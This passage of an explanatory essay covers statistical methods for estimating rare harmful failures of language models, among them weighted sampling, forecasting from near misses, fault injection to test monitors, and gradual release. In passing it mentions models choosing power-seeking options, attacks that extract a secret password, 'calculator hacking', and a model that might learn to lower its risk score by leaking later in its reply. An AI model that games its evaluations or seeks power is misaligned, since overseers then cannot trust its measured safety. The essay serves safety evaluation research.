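Without the weights, the developer would have calculated 50 in 100,000. A single failure among the other conversations would have raised the weighted estimate to about 11 in 100,000. Even with no failures in that group, the results are still consistent, by the rule of three, with an overall rate of about 30 in 100,000, so oversampling is efficient only if the developer already knows where most of the failures are.

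Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's replies. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which produces an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. Each harmful reply from the unsafe version then counts according to this weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes this reply ÷ probability that the unsafe version does

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The team tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 weighted replies gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

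The ordinary replies also showed that checking one answer per question can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B produced only their single most likely reply, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 tries at each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

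The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Its smallest estimates are also hard to check. For one request, it estimated a five-in-a-trillion chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully, which is too small to confirm or refute with 10,000 ordinary replies.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only a model's replies. The method tries a set of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations on them and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final set crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

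Researchers measured how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote extremely long answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they used a formula to build the prompts from words and word fragments in another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate rates in real use. The method can compare two models under the same artificial conditions.

### Extrapolating from near misses

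Provoking severe failures on purpose can be dangerous even in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case from queries that have not yet caused a failure. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model gives a harmful reply, however small, and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, with constants a and b, to the share of queries that exceed each one:

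ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

The worst of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Putting 1/n into the equation gives:

forecast score = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1 per cent. −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For 100,000 queries, −ln p would be 3.89, or a p of about 2 per cent. The developer would therefore have forecast a query about 20 times as dangerous as nearly any in a test of 1,000.

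To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, p was the probability that the tested model would respond with one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute to measure than the probability of any harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

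The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with about 250-fold for a simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

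They also tested whether different instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no test instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in these cases.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was about 60 times too low.

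They say a forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. To show what happens when a test lacks those queries, they built a game in which users try to get a secret password out of a model. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the messages. A test of 44 messages usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the test gave little warning of the worst attacks.

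Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its failures follow the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic messages about threefold, but the forecast did not improve for 7 of the 40 groups of messages they held back for testing. They trained only models with up to 8 billion weights. They also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

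### A new tool or use

Neither a list of failure modes nor a test sample covers something that was absent when engineers made it. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot the ability to send payments. None of the old conversations includes a payment, so engineers can't use a million replies without an error to bound how often the chatbot will pay the wrong person. Oversampling doesn't help, because weighting the results to match real use means dividing by the share of payments in the test, which is zero. Engineers can't extrapolate from near misses either, because the old conversations contain none involving payments. A list of failure modes also omits payments until someone thinks to add them.

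Models built on physical laws have an advantage here. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) cites several weather forecasting studies in which physical models handled record-breaking events better than models that had learned from past data. Physical models can still be wrong, as the errors of the standard shearing formula show.

A large sample does not make up for the wrong conditions. Testing more conversations in the same simulation would have made OpenAI's estimate of calculator hacking more precise, but it would not have corrected the 21-fold error.

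### The limits of software testing

Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before language models existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

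The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours, a common target for airliners, still means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. The most frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and retraining a language model can change behaviour unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix.

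Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly in service but that testers can run quickly. If a computer receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because a developer can run millions of test conversations in parallel.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that fast computers make very long simulated tests possible. But doubts about the simulator, and about the program that checks each answer, then become the main limit on what a test can prove. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence would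 take 30 million tests without a failure. For a later British reactor design, the limit was one in a billion, which would take 3 billion such tests.

### Fault injection, gradual release and monitoring

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for avionics, but questions whether the software has to be so reliable. A software failure may harm nobody if a safeguard catches it, and engineers can test the safeguard by causing the failure deliberately. Hardware-in-the-loop testers do this when they freeze a sensor reading. An AI developer could insert a harmful command into the record of an agent's work and see whether the monitor stops it.

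This needs far fewer tests. If the monitor catches all of 300 inserted commands, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1 per cent. An agent that issues such a command once in 10 million tasks would then cause harm at most about once in a billion tasks. The calculation assumes that real failures are no harder to catch than the inserted ones, and that the agent and the monitor do not fail for the same reason. Butler and Finelli object to a similar assumption about aircraft software, that separately written programs fail independently, because testing cannot confirm it at such low failure rates. Independence is even more doubtful when the agent and its monitor are versions of the same model.

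A developer who releases a model gradually accepts that the evidence before deployment is incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could meet a less strict requirement at the start of their working lives, if society openly decides how much risk to accept. A developer might release a model to a few users, wait for a clean record and then expand. The steps have to be small because, after n conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so a next stage ten times as large could still contain as many as 30 failures. The early users may also be unlike the later ones, and developers can learn little from office workers' conversations about what criminals will try. If society cannot accept a failure even once, the developer has to prevent it, and releasing the model to fewer people is not enough.

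Monitoring is necessary because calculations made before release can be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates as "so often wrong". Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the most dangerous queries a model receives in use and updating the forecast as they arrive. A developer could then see the risk rising before the first failure and would rely less on test queries that may not match real ones.

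Gradual release can delay the discovery of rare failures through monitoring. If a model handles 10 million conversations a day, a one-in-10-million failure will occur about once a day, and a good monitor should find it within a week. If the developer limits the model to 1 per cent of that traffic, the same failure will occur about once every 100 days. The limit protects users, but there is an 87 per cent chance that the failure will not occur during a two-week trial.
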